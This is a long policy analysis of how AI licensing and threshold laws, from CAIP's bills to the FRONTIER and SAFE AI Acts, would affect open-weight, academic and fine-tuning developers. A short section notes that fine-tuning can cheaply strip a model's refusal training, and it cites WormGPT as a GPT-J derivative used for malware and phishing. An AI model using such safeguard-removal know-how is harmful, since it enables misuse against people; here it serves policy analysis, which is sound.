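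Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a sample definition of the companies a law should cover. It would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one.

They argue in part that compute thresholds already miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, yet a 10^26 threshold would almost certainly not have covered it. Compute is also becoming harder to count. The later stages of training used to take about 1% of total compute, and industry observers put the figure at 10 to 20% by 2025. Lawmakers also have to decide whether to count compute twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. If states answer such questions differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

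They also argue that some of the worst risks don't come from a single model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety monitoring, or a foreign government might steal a new training method. Dozens of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model, even though none would cross a compute threshold. A regulator that supervises the whole company can ask about all of these risks. It can also require reports at regular intervals, so that no one has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. That decision is necessary under SB 53, which requires a new report for every "substantially modified" model.

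The $1 billion test would protect non-commercial developers better than the state laws do. The computing time for Apertus would have cost about $12 million at commercial rates, roughly an eightieth of the threshold. The test counts only spending on AI development, so a university's spending on its hospital would not count towards the $1 billion. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, for instance in banking and labour law.

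The approach is weak when a small organisation trains a capable model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against thresholds based on general features of a developer, such as headcount, citing DeepSeek as a small company with a hugely influential model. They also worry that such thresholds would cover giant firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. A test based on AI spending avoids covering those firms but can still miss small developers of capable models. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run the size of Kimi K2's would cost around $4 million. A newcomer could spend many times that on staff and experiments and still be far below $1 billion.

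Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would cover too little if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that "we do not have any very good answer" to the risks from models behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms could build models with these abilities, a second set of rules might cover them. Otherwise, governments might consider strict limits on using or possessing powerful models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work. They are more confident about investing heavily in defences. For open-source developers, a rule aimed at big companies is therefore the safest choice now, but if it fails, its replacement could affect everyone who has downloaded a model.

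The state laws compromise by using compute to determine whether a developer is covered and revenue to determine how much it has to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan call combining model and company tests a sensible intermediate step. California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

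### The cliff objection

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that exempting cheap or low-compute models only postpones the problem, because the exemptions create a "regulatory cliff" near or behind the frontier that open models will reach as they grow. Some open models have already reached it in the EU.

The article mostly discusses laws that make developers liable for what other people do with their models. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and close a user's account. A developer that releases its weights can do neither, so the same legal duty is harder for it to meet. The article argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only on good evidence, though it accepts that the government could require outside testing before release.

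The objection is right about the EU, as Llama 3.1-405B shows. Crossing 10^25 FLOP also adds more obligations for an open developer than for a closed one, which already had to keep the full documentation below the threshold. Apertus is at two-thirds of the threshold, so the Swiss team would have to consider the limit when planning a larger successor.

The argument is less persuasive about SB 53. A small developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish a page of basic facts and report any serious incidents. Obligations increase more sharply at $500 million in revenue, which few open-source groups will reach. Even for large companies, the law is written to allow open release. Their safety frameworks must explain how they protect "unreleased" weights, so they remain free to publish a model. Under a licensing rule, by contrast, crossing the threshold would take a developer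 from owing nothing to needing permission to proceed.

The usual reply to criticism of the thresholds is that governments can update them. Bommasani and colleagues say laws should allow the measure to be replaced, as well as the number changed. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must take advice from academics and the open-source community, and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. But it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. Regulators in New York and Illinois will also suggest amendments, in yearly reports that begin in 2028 and 2029.

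California's review is meant to keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier" and at well-resourced developers. If the legislature updates the law accordingly, the compute threshold will rise with the largest training runs, and most open-source and academic developers will never reach it. But the finding about smaller companies could be used to justify lowering the threshold instead. Open developers can therefore rely on the threshold rising only as long as legislators worry more about burdening small developers than about what those developers' models can do.

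## Proposals that would require permission to train or release

All the laws described so far let a developer go ahead without government permission. The most detailed proposal to change that is a model bill published by the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in April 2024, the spring after the dispute over CAIP's trillion-token threshold. In *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, went through the bill section by section. He supports most of its core ideas but thinks some of its thresholds are too low.

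The bill would create a federal agency and sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those whose final training run took less than 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At first, those at or above 10^24 FLOP that don't meet the criteria for a higher tier | Register before training, then test every month |
| High concern | Those with an ability that could pose a major security risk, or with abilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
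| Extremely high concern | The agency would define these within 12 months | The agency would set deployment requirements within 30 months |

The medium tier requires disclosure and testing but not permission. However, a model can move into the high tier partway through its training.

### Where academic models would fall

When CAIP published the bill, only one of the non-commercial models counted earlier had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. That was Falcon 180B, from the state institute in Abu Dhabi. By late 2026 there were nine, all of which would be in the medium tier on compute alone. The smaller Apertus and Olmo models and both EuroLLM models would be in the lowest tier.

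A developer in the medium tier would have to register who was training the model, for what purpose, where, and the maximum compute they would use. It would also have to give the model's final test scores, which Mowshowitz finds odd because the model wouldn't exist yet. The monthly tests would be a modest burden, since developers usually test their unfinished models anyway. Olmo 3 32B took about 56 days from start to finish, so it would have needed one or two rounds of tests, and Apertus about three.

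If a model scored 80% on any of the benchmarks listed in the bill, it would count as high-concern, and the developer would have to report this and stop training. A panel of three judges would then have 60 days to decide on a permit, and the bill allows for the possibility that the agency will miss this deadline. In 60 days, the 4,096 chips that trained Apertus can provide 5.9 million chip-hours, about as many as the whole training run used. During such a pause, the Swiss supercomputing centre would presumably lend the chips to other scientists, and the Apertus team would have to ask for them back.

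How soon this happened to a university would depend on the benchmarks. Olmo 3 32B scores 75% on MMLU, so if the benchmarks were about as easy, its successor might well reach 80%. The agency would review the thresholds for the high tier every year, but Mowshowitz points out that the clause covers only thresholds that have become inadequate, and says it should also cover ones that are no longer necessary. Without that change, a fixed score would eventually require permits for models years behind the frontier.

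### Four permits for one model

Each of the four permits is narrow. A hardware permit covers one set of machines, and its holder must apply again before making a substantial change. A training permit covers one system with the features named in the application. A weights permit allows its holder to possess one particular set of weights, and a deployment permit covers one final version of a model for a stated group of users.

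A company that owns its data centre could submit all four applications itself. For a project like Apertus, the supercomputing centre would probably apply for the hardware permit and the universities for the other three. The rules would suit volunteer projects like Pluralis's even less, because machines join and leave throughout, so the hardware is always changing. Jules Robins, the only person who took up Mowshowitz's public invitation to read the bill, criticised it for ignoring the possibility of training a frontier model without gathering specialised chips in one place.

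Fully open projects often publish weights saved at many points during training so that others can study how the model developed. If each version counts as a separate set of weights, one research release could need dozens of permits.

The judges would score each application on several factors instead of checking it against fixed requirements. The factors include the applicant's plans for liability insurance, proven ability to forecast a model's capabilities, resources, and reputation. Mowshowitz worries that so much discretion would let the government favour insiders and shut out newcomers. A famous university might do well on reputation, but a new volunteer group would do badly on nearly every factor.

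A rejected applicant could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Training a model after a rejection would be a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanour punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz notes the odd result that someone who never applies risks a much shorter sentence than someone who applies, is refused and trains the model anyway.

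The bill makes two concessions that sound helpful to small developers. One is a fast track, with a form of less than two pages, for systems such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. Like the fast track that CAIP promised in 2023, it favours systems with a narrow purpose over general-purpose language models. Mowshowitz would base the fast track on a system's underlying abilities, which would suit universities better because their models are general but comparatively weak. Robins sees a danger that the fast track could admit models with very broad abilities, since even a narrow task like predicting supply and demand might require one.

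The other concession exempts research and open-source applicants from the application fee, which the bill doesn't set. The exemption would be worth little to open-source developers if, as Mowshowitz argues, their applications are bound to fail.

### Why published weights fail the criteria

The judges would consider seven things before granting a deployment permit:

1. Evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended.
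2. A plan for tracing how people use it.
3. A plan for keeping it out of places that lack adequate AI safety laws.
4. A plan for preventing later changes, such as fine-tuning, from making it more dangerous.
5. A plan for monitoring it and, if necessary, shutting it down.
6. The danger that it could speed up AI development, or survive and spread on its own.
7. The danger that it could directly help cause a catastrophe, for instance with biological weapons or hacking.

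Mowshowitz argues that a model with public weights fails the first five criteria. Once people have copies, the developer can't see how they're used, keep them out of a particular country or switch them off. Anyone can fine-tune a copy, which could undo its alignment and make it more dangerous. If the agency took its own criteria seriously, it would have to refuse every open-weight release in the high tier.

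The criteria for a weights permit lead to the same result. They include preventing theft and limiting access to people with the proper permits. Everyone who downloaded an open-weight model would possess its weights, so a lawful release would seem to require a permit for each of them.

CAIP anticipated the objection and included a separate clause on open-source systems, which requires the agency to consider their risks and benefits fairly. The risks include the difficulty of removing an open model from the market if it later proves dangerous, and the benefits are those of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development". The clause also rules out "automatic determinations", so the judges couldn't refuse an application just because the weights would be public. Because the bill sets no pass mark, an applicant could fail five of the seven criteria and still get a permit.

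Mowshowitz doesn't take this clause seriously because he thinks judges who applied the criteria honestly would refuse anyway. He is probably right if the model has a dangerous ability, since the benefits of openness would have to be enormous to justify giving everyone permanent help with a biological weapon.

But a model can also be in the high tier only because it is near the frontier, even if nobody has found a dangerous ability in it. The sixth and seventh criteria could then favour release, since they concern what the model can do, whoever controls it. The developer could fine-tune the model in the most harmful ways the developer could think of and show the judges that the result was still safe. The instruction to weigh benefits might then decide the case. A university could make the same argument for a model that reached the high tier only through a benchmark score. The clause is therefore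 more useful than Mowshowitz allows, though it would not help the developer of a model with a known dangerous ability.

Mowshowitz challenges supporters of open weights to explain how they would achieve the bill's aims without restricting the weights, and reports that none has done so. The adaptation policies Toner recommends are a partial answer, but they take time and won't work against every threat.

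Liability might stop an open release even if the agency allowed it. The bill would make developers strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful, and being open source would be no defence. A university could be sued over a version of its model that a stranger had altered. Its lawyers might well block the release before a judge reviewed the application.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also objected on constitutional grounds, calling the proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government order that blocks publication, and American courts seldom allow one. Mowshowitz dismissed the objection as crying wolf but did not give a legal answer. The objection is strongest for open-weight developers, because releasing weights is closer to publishing than running a paid service, but it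 would still depend on whether the courts treated weights as speech.

### The 2025 version

The Center for AI Policy (2025) published a narrower bill the following April. It exempts any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training and anyone who makes AI with limited applications. Independent auditors would have to confirm that a covered system had adequate safeguards. A federal office would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The bill keeps emergency powers and security standards for data centres, and adds compensation for innocent parties affected by an emergency order.

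The spending test removes nearly all of the burden on academics. Its limit is similar to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, so a university could train a model many times larger than Apertus without a permit.

But the test also exempts developers that CAIP once wanted to regulate. In 2023 Larsen wanted the government to be able to stop people from improving the best open model. Under the 2025 bill, a company could probably publish a leading open-weight model without spending enough to need a permit.

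Even the largest companies could be exempt if the law counted only the cost of the final training run. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, like Grok 4's, costs about $700 million. CAIP presumably meant a developer's total spending on training, including experiments and failed runs.

### Approval in advance, and a power to block

Members of Congress have since proposed two kinds of rules. Some would make developers wait for government approval, while others would let them go ahead unless an official intervenes. Only the first kind is licensing in the strict sense. An overworked agency might take months to approve a small academic release, but it would probably never look at the release if it only had the power to block it.

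The table gives the main federal proposals as they stood in early December 2026. None had become law.

| Proposal | What it covers | Control over a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Models above 10^26 operations | Emergency order to suspend or restrict | Introduced in the House in July |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Advanced AI | Power to block | Put forward without the July version's lead sponsor |
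| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI | Approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Testing and safety standards before deployment, and a power to block | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits | Prohibition | Introduced in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The most powerful systems | Developer must be able to shut them down | Introduced in the House in July |

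Any bill that Congress does not pass lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the July version of the **FRONTIER Act** with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Another sponsor, Scott Franklin, said the bill targets "the handful of companies" with the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

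The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three levels of duties, each added to the ones below. To move up a level, a developer must meet both a revenue and a spending threshold, measured over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
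| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The bill licenses the organisations that assess the largest developers, but the developers themselves need no permission to train or release a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers.

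The Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains the limits on this power. The Secretary must find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day.

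The July version would barely affect non-commercial developers. It has no exemption for universities, but none has trained a model with close to 10^26 operations. A university that did would have only the lowest level of duties unless it also spent $1 billion on AI in three years. This spending test protects rich universities much better than California's revenue test does.

Open-weight release is legal under the bill, but it counts as deployment. Publishing the weights of a model that was previously available only as a service can also be a "substantial modification", which requires a new report. The security rules apply only to "nonpublic" weights. An emergency order would do little about a model already released, since the developer could take down its own download page but not other people's copies. The order would not apply to an open-weight model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations,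 such as GLM-5.3, however good it was at hacking.

In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz describes the first analysis of the bill to appear, by someone he does not name who had put the text through an AI model. That person accepted that the bill would not kill open source but objected that the regulator could move the thresholds. Part of the objection is answered by the bill's text, which allows the regulator to raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not to lower them. Only Congress could lower them to the level of academic models.

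That protection conflicts with the regulator's duty to set thresholds that cover every developer whose activities present a catastrophic risk, while taking more efficient algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the regulator can't do. CAIP's 2024 bill has the opposite bias, since its yearly review was meant to correct thresholds that had become too weak.

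Hashim and colleagues describe Trahan's revised version as the least prescriptive of the three main bills under debate in December, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte was still in talks but had not formally joined the bill. The July version would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills.

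Senator Schiff's **MONITOR Act** is the clearest case of licensing among the three proposals. Independent organisations would evaluate the models that need approval. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The number of universities that would need approval to release a model depends on the compute threshold the bill sets for advanced AI. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would affect none of the non-commercial developers counted earlier, while 10^24 would affect seven. Open-weight developers would also have more at stake in each decision than a company like OpenAI, which can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Officials would have good reason to be slower and stricter in approving an open-weight release because it can't be reversed.

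The **SAFE AI Act** is a draft bill sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on November 19, and Targeted News Service carried Beyer's announcement of the full draft on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

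This is a power to block, but it comes close to licensing because testing has to come first and the standards are binding. It could also affect training, since the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast a developer's models improved or the resources that went into them. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the measures would take 18 months to come into effect, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

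The **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and would pause advanced AI development. A November 2026 article in the magazine Reason argued in its headline that the ban would "criminalize today's AI". If current commercial models do have any of the listed traits, the ban would soon cover open-weight models too, because the best of them are only months behind. A university would have no permit to apply for, whatever precautions it took. Models as weak as Apertus might lack the traits, but the pause could still prevent the university from training a stronger one.

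Other proposals fall between prior approval and a power to block. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed a licensing plan in 2023, introduced a bill in 2025 that would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The stated purpose of the bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give Congress data for later decisions. A university above the threshold would have to wait for the tests, even if the government had no plan to refuse permission.

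In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a different bill. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block certain models judged unsafe. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not published a text, but the bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, which probably excludes any model a university has trained.

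In October, Politico published a draft bill from Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill might make it harder for the government to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

### The SAFE AI Act and open-weight release

Mowshowitz's argument about CAIP's permits can also be made against the SAFE AI Act. The provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe do not forbid developers from publishing weights, so critics who say the draft would end open-weight release have to show that its other requirements would have that effect.

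The safety standards are the best evidence for the objection. If the government required developers to monitor everyone who used a frontier model, or to be able to shut it down, no open-weight model could comply. But a standard could instead limit what a model can do in tests, including tests on fine-tuned versions, and some open-weight models would pass. The draft would therefore let officials end open-weight release at the frontier, depending on the standards they wrote.

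Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. Like the liability laws that AI Frontiers criticises, this would be harder on developers that publish their weights. If a model still counted as the original developer's after a stranger had fine-tuned it, few companies would risk publishing a frontier model, even if the standards allowed it.

The sponsors' public statements do not settle how the bill would affect open-weight developers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes Jacobs as promising "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy says that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Neither mentions open weights. Jacobs is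 describing only the emergency power, but the ordinary standards and the liability rules are a greater threat to open-weight developers. Maloy's principle is compatible with open release if it requires companies to test their models but not to control how people use them.

The objection does not apply to most non-commercial developers. The sponsors present the bill as a law about frontier models, and Apertus and Olmo are far from the frontier. The bill could still affect universities if the final text set a low threshold or stopped companies from publishing the stronger models that academics study.

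Much would depend on the officials in charge. In July 2026 the commentator Andrew Curran, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had met several laboratories to discuss helping American open models catch up with Chinese ones. A department with that aim is unlikely to write standards that no open model can meet, but a later administration could change the standards.

Mowshowitz thinks no wording can completely resolve the conflict, because a law can't both let anyone publish any model they like and prevent catastrophic misuse of those models. This seems right for a model that is already dangerous, but it leaves open how many models are dangerous.

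The AI Kill Switch Act avoids the conflict by not covering published weights. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Mowshowitz reads it as applying only to models that a company runs for its customers, so open-weight developers would not have to control other people's copies. He expects supporters of open models to worry anyway, because a later Congress could remove the exemption and open-weight developers would then have no way to comply.

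## Developers reached through the models they build on

Most academics and hobbyists who work with language models adapt or study models that others have trained, so counts of training runs leave them out. A licensing rule could still reach them by treating their modified version as a new model that needs its own licence, or by stopping the original developer from releasing the base model.

### How many models derive from others

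CAIP's critics raised the issue in 2023. One searched Hugging Face for Llama 2 about six weeks after its release and got 3,276 results. The critic who counted about 2,000 language-model papers among 15,000 AI preprints also noted that people had downloaded the most popular Llama 2 weights over 500,000 times.

The numbers are now far larger. In March Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448, with 180 to 210 added each day, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. By the end of November the Qwen count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news story. Downloads have grown even faster. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists 152 million downloads for one 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, about 300 times the 2023 figure for Llama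 2.

The derivative counts depend heavily on the method. Hugging Face's March figure rises from 113,000 to over 200,000 if it includes every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had over 300,000 derivatives, about twice what Hugging Face counted that month. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024, but Hugging Face's ratio of Qwen to Llama derivatives implies only about 32,000 in August 2026. People are unlikely to have deleted 50,000 models, so the two counts presumably used different definitions.

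Many derivatives involve no new training. A common kind is a quantised copy, which stores each parameter with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Others are the same weights in another file format. The third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's August report was Unsloth, an account that publishes quantised copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning. Lambert and Brand leave out re-uploads for home computers and any model with five or fewer downloads. Even with these exclusions, they attribute a jump in June 2024 mostly to spam. In their filtered data, Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 and Llama for 11%.

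Few of these models have many users. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of the August report, says that 85.6% of all models on the site had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total. If Qwen's derivatives are typical, about 25,000 of the 170,000 have at least 200 downloads. Even fewer people made them, since one person can upload dozens of versions. But many groups never upload the models they adapt, so far more people could be fine-tuning models than publishing them.

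Download counts are an even less reliable measure of how many people use a model. Automated software tests repeatedly download the same small models, and a company that downloads a model once may run it for thousands of employees.

There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of the share of research papers that depend on open weights. The 2023 figure of 2,000 in 15,000 doesn't measure this, because a paper about language models may use only a company's paid service, and papers in other fields may use open weights. One hint is that only 17% of respondents to the 2024 survey of academic researchers trained even small models from scratch.

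### When a modified model counts as a new one

The EU's AI Act does not say when somebody who modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the result. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) proposes that this should happen only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

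The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. If someone adjusts all of a model's parameters, a third of the original compute is enough to train on roughly a third as many tokens as the original developer used, whatever the model's size.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower figure, 15%, for a different purpose. They want to stop a company from training a model to just below a legal threshold and then continuing under the name of fine-tuning. Their calculation uses a scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, in which a model's loss (its error in predicting new text) is proportional to compute^−0.15. They estimate that random variation in the loss is about 1%, so they look for a fall of 2% before calling an improvement real. That requires

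0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute, or an increase of 14.4%, which they round up.

The table below applies the two thresholds to a base model trained with 10^25 FLOP, in this case one with 70 billion parameters and about 24 trillion training tokens. The last row is the fine-tuning run from the first section, which is large for an academic project. Costs assume $2 per hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, and the last column ignores memory limits.

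| Modification | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens | Cost | Time on eight A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guideline, one third | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion | $4.7 million | 106 years |
| Proposal, 15% | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3.6 trillion | $2.1 million | 48 years |
| Academic fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10^20 | 1 billion | $600 | 5 days |

The academic run is about 8,000 times too small for the EU threshold and 3,600 times too small for the other threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the original compute, and even 1% would fall far below both thresholds. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present. The non-commercial projects most likely to qualify adapt a model to a new language by continuing its training on a huge amount of text, as Jais 3's developers did for Arabic.

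The two rules also have different consequences. A developer who crosses the EU's threshold becomes a provider, but if the base model is below the systemic-risk level, the duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. A developer who makes a large enough change to a systemic-risk model takes on the full duties for such models. Under the 15% proposal, crossing the line only makes the fine-tuning compute count toward the law's main threshold. If that threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned with 15% more has a total of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP and remains exempt.

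Pistillo and Villalobos seem to overlook this when they write that their rule would bring models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP within a 10^26 threshold. Such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning to meet the threshold, so the rule would cover fewer small developers than their example suggests.

Small changes in the wording could still bring ordinary laboratories under the rules. If a modifier doesn't know the compute used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the EU guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP for most models. Eight A100s would reach that in about 13 months. An earlier draft set it at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for every model, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The same machine would have passed that in five weeks, so a university group with one serious project could have become a provider.

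California's vetoed SB 1047 also set a fixed threshold, but a much higher one. Fine-tuning a model already above 10^26 FLOP would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost over $10 million.

Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest that a law could cover any model distilled from one above the threshold, however little compute the new model took. This would affect many more academics, because distillation is cheap and therefore attractive to universities. If any of the models that generated K2-Horizon's synthetic text was above the threshold, a licensing law with this rule might cover even the K2-Horizon model designed for phones. As an alternative, they suggest adjusting the new model's compute figure to account for a saving of up to tenfold, which would affect far fewer small models.

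### Cheap changes that matter

The case for exempting small modifications is that they rarely give a model new general abilities and are too common for a regulator to track. Pistillo and Villalobos add that a threshold of 15% would spare individuals, small organisations and research centres.

But some dangerous changes are also small. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests largely through fine-tuning, and anyone with the weights can undo this with more fine-tuning. If undoing it takes 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, the training would need about 2 × 10^18 FLOP for a 70-billion-parameter model and cost around $3. It wouldn't make the model better at predicting text in general, so the calculation behind the 15% figure doesn't apply to it.

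Fine-tuning can also add ability cheaply. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that one method drastically improved a model's performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1% of the original compute. For a 10^25 FLOP model, that compute costs $14,000 to $140,000, which many criminals could afford.

Criminals have already adapted open models. Nobel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a tool built on GPT-J for writing malware and convincing phishing emails. EleutherAI's GPT-J has only 6 billion parameters. A compute threshold high enough to spare most university models would have covered neither GPT-J nor WormGPT.

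The EU guidelines leave some room to deal with such cases, because the one-third test is only an indication of whether the model's capabilities or risk have changed significantly. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one third, and a researcher would reasonably rely on that.

A law could instead require a licence for every modification of a powerful model. CAIP's 2024 bill came close, since it would have made it a crime to improve a frontier model without a permit. If every modification of the Qwen family needed a licence, the regulator would receive around 200 applications a day, compared with about 15 a year under one of the relative thresholds in Kumar and Manning's forecast. Many would be for quantised copies, unless the law excluded them.

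The regulator would also have trouble finding people who didn't apply. It could order Hugging Face to remove unlicensed models, which would probably stop academics from sharing them there, since they publish under their own names. But the order would do little about people who fine-tune a model at home and keep it or share it privately. The 2023 critics were right that a licence requirement for fine-tuning Llama 2 would have been nearly unenforceable, though a requirement for publishing fine-tuned versions on a large website would be easier to enforce.

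Harmful modifications can't be identified by the compute they use, because removing safeguards takes no more compute than teaching a model to summarise medical notes. I expect legislators worried about modifications that need so little compute to place the burden on the base model's developer, who is easier to find. SB 1047 would have done this in part. Nobel and colleagues argue that its safety duties would have continued after release in ways that open-weight frontier developers could not satisfy. Under such rules, an academic who fine-tunes models would need no licence, but might have no new open-weight model to work on.

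### When the base model stays private

How much academics would lose depends on which base models a rule keeps private. The most downloaded models are small. According to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads where the size is known, and models with over 100 billion account for 1%. The models under a billion include many that aren't chatbots, such as classifiers. Among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, those with under 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads.

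Even a very popular recent model would probably fall below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 凤凰网 reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, gained popularity on Hugging Face faster than any model before it. To reach 10^25 FLOP with 27 billion parameters, it would have needed 62 trillion training tokens, more than twice as many as any non-commercial model in the earlier tables used.

A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would be much more disruptive. A 7-billion-parameter model crosses it after training on about 24 trillion tokens, and K2-Horizon 7B is already almost exactly at the threshold. Developers could respond by training small models on less text, but then everyone who adapts those models would start from a weaker one.

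American developers depend heavily on Chinese releases, which a US licensing rule would not stop. In the first seven months of 2026, most open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻. Some were only quantised or converted for particular chips. If a US law treated each adaptation as a new release, an American university might need a licence to publish its version while the Chinese original stayed available to everyone.

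A developer can also withhold a model from a region even if no government has refused permission. The Llama 4 licence, reproduced in an Open Source Initiative study of open models, gives no rights over the multimodal models to individuals who live in the EU or companies based there. The licence includes no explanation, but in 2024 Meta had blamed a similar decision on unpredictable regulation in Europe. A European researcher would not gain these rights by complying with the regulations.

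Under the EU guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market, anyone else who builds it into a product there normally becomes the model's provider, regardless of how much compute they used. This matters more to start-ups than to academics, but a university spin-off could become responsible for documenting a model it did not train.

### Research that needs the weights

Some research is impossible through a company's chat service. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, so they need to read, and often change, the numbers that pass between its layers.

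*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines how models count the letters in a word. It uses Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and compares base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The experiments ran on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's own answers influence its later ones. It tests 22 open-weight models with up to 73 billion parameters, running those with up to 32 billion on one or two graphics cards. For 12 of the smaller models, it also tests a copy with the same design but random weights, a control that no ordinary paid service offers.

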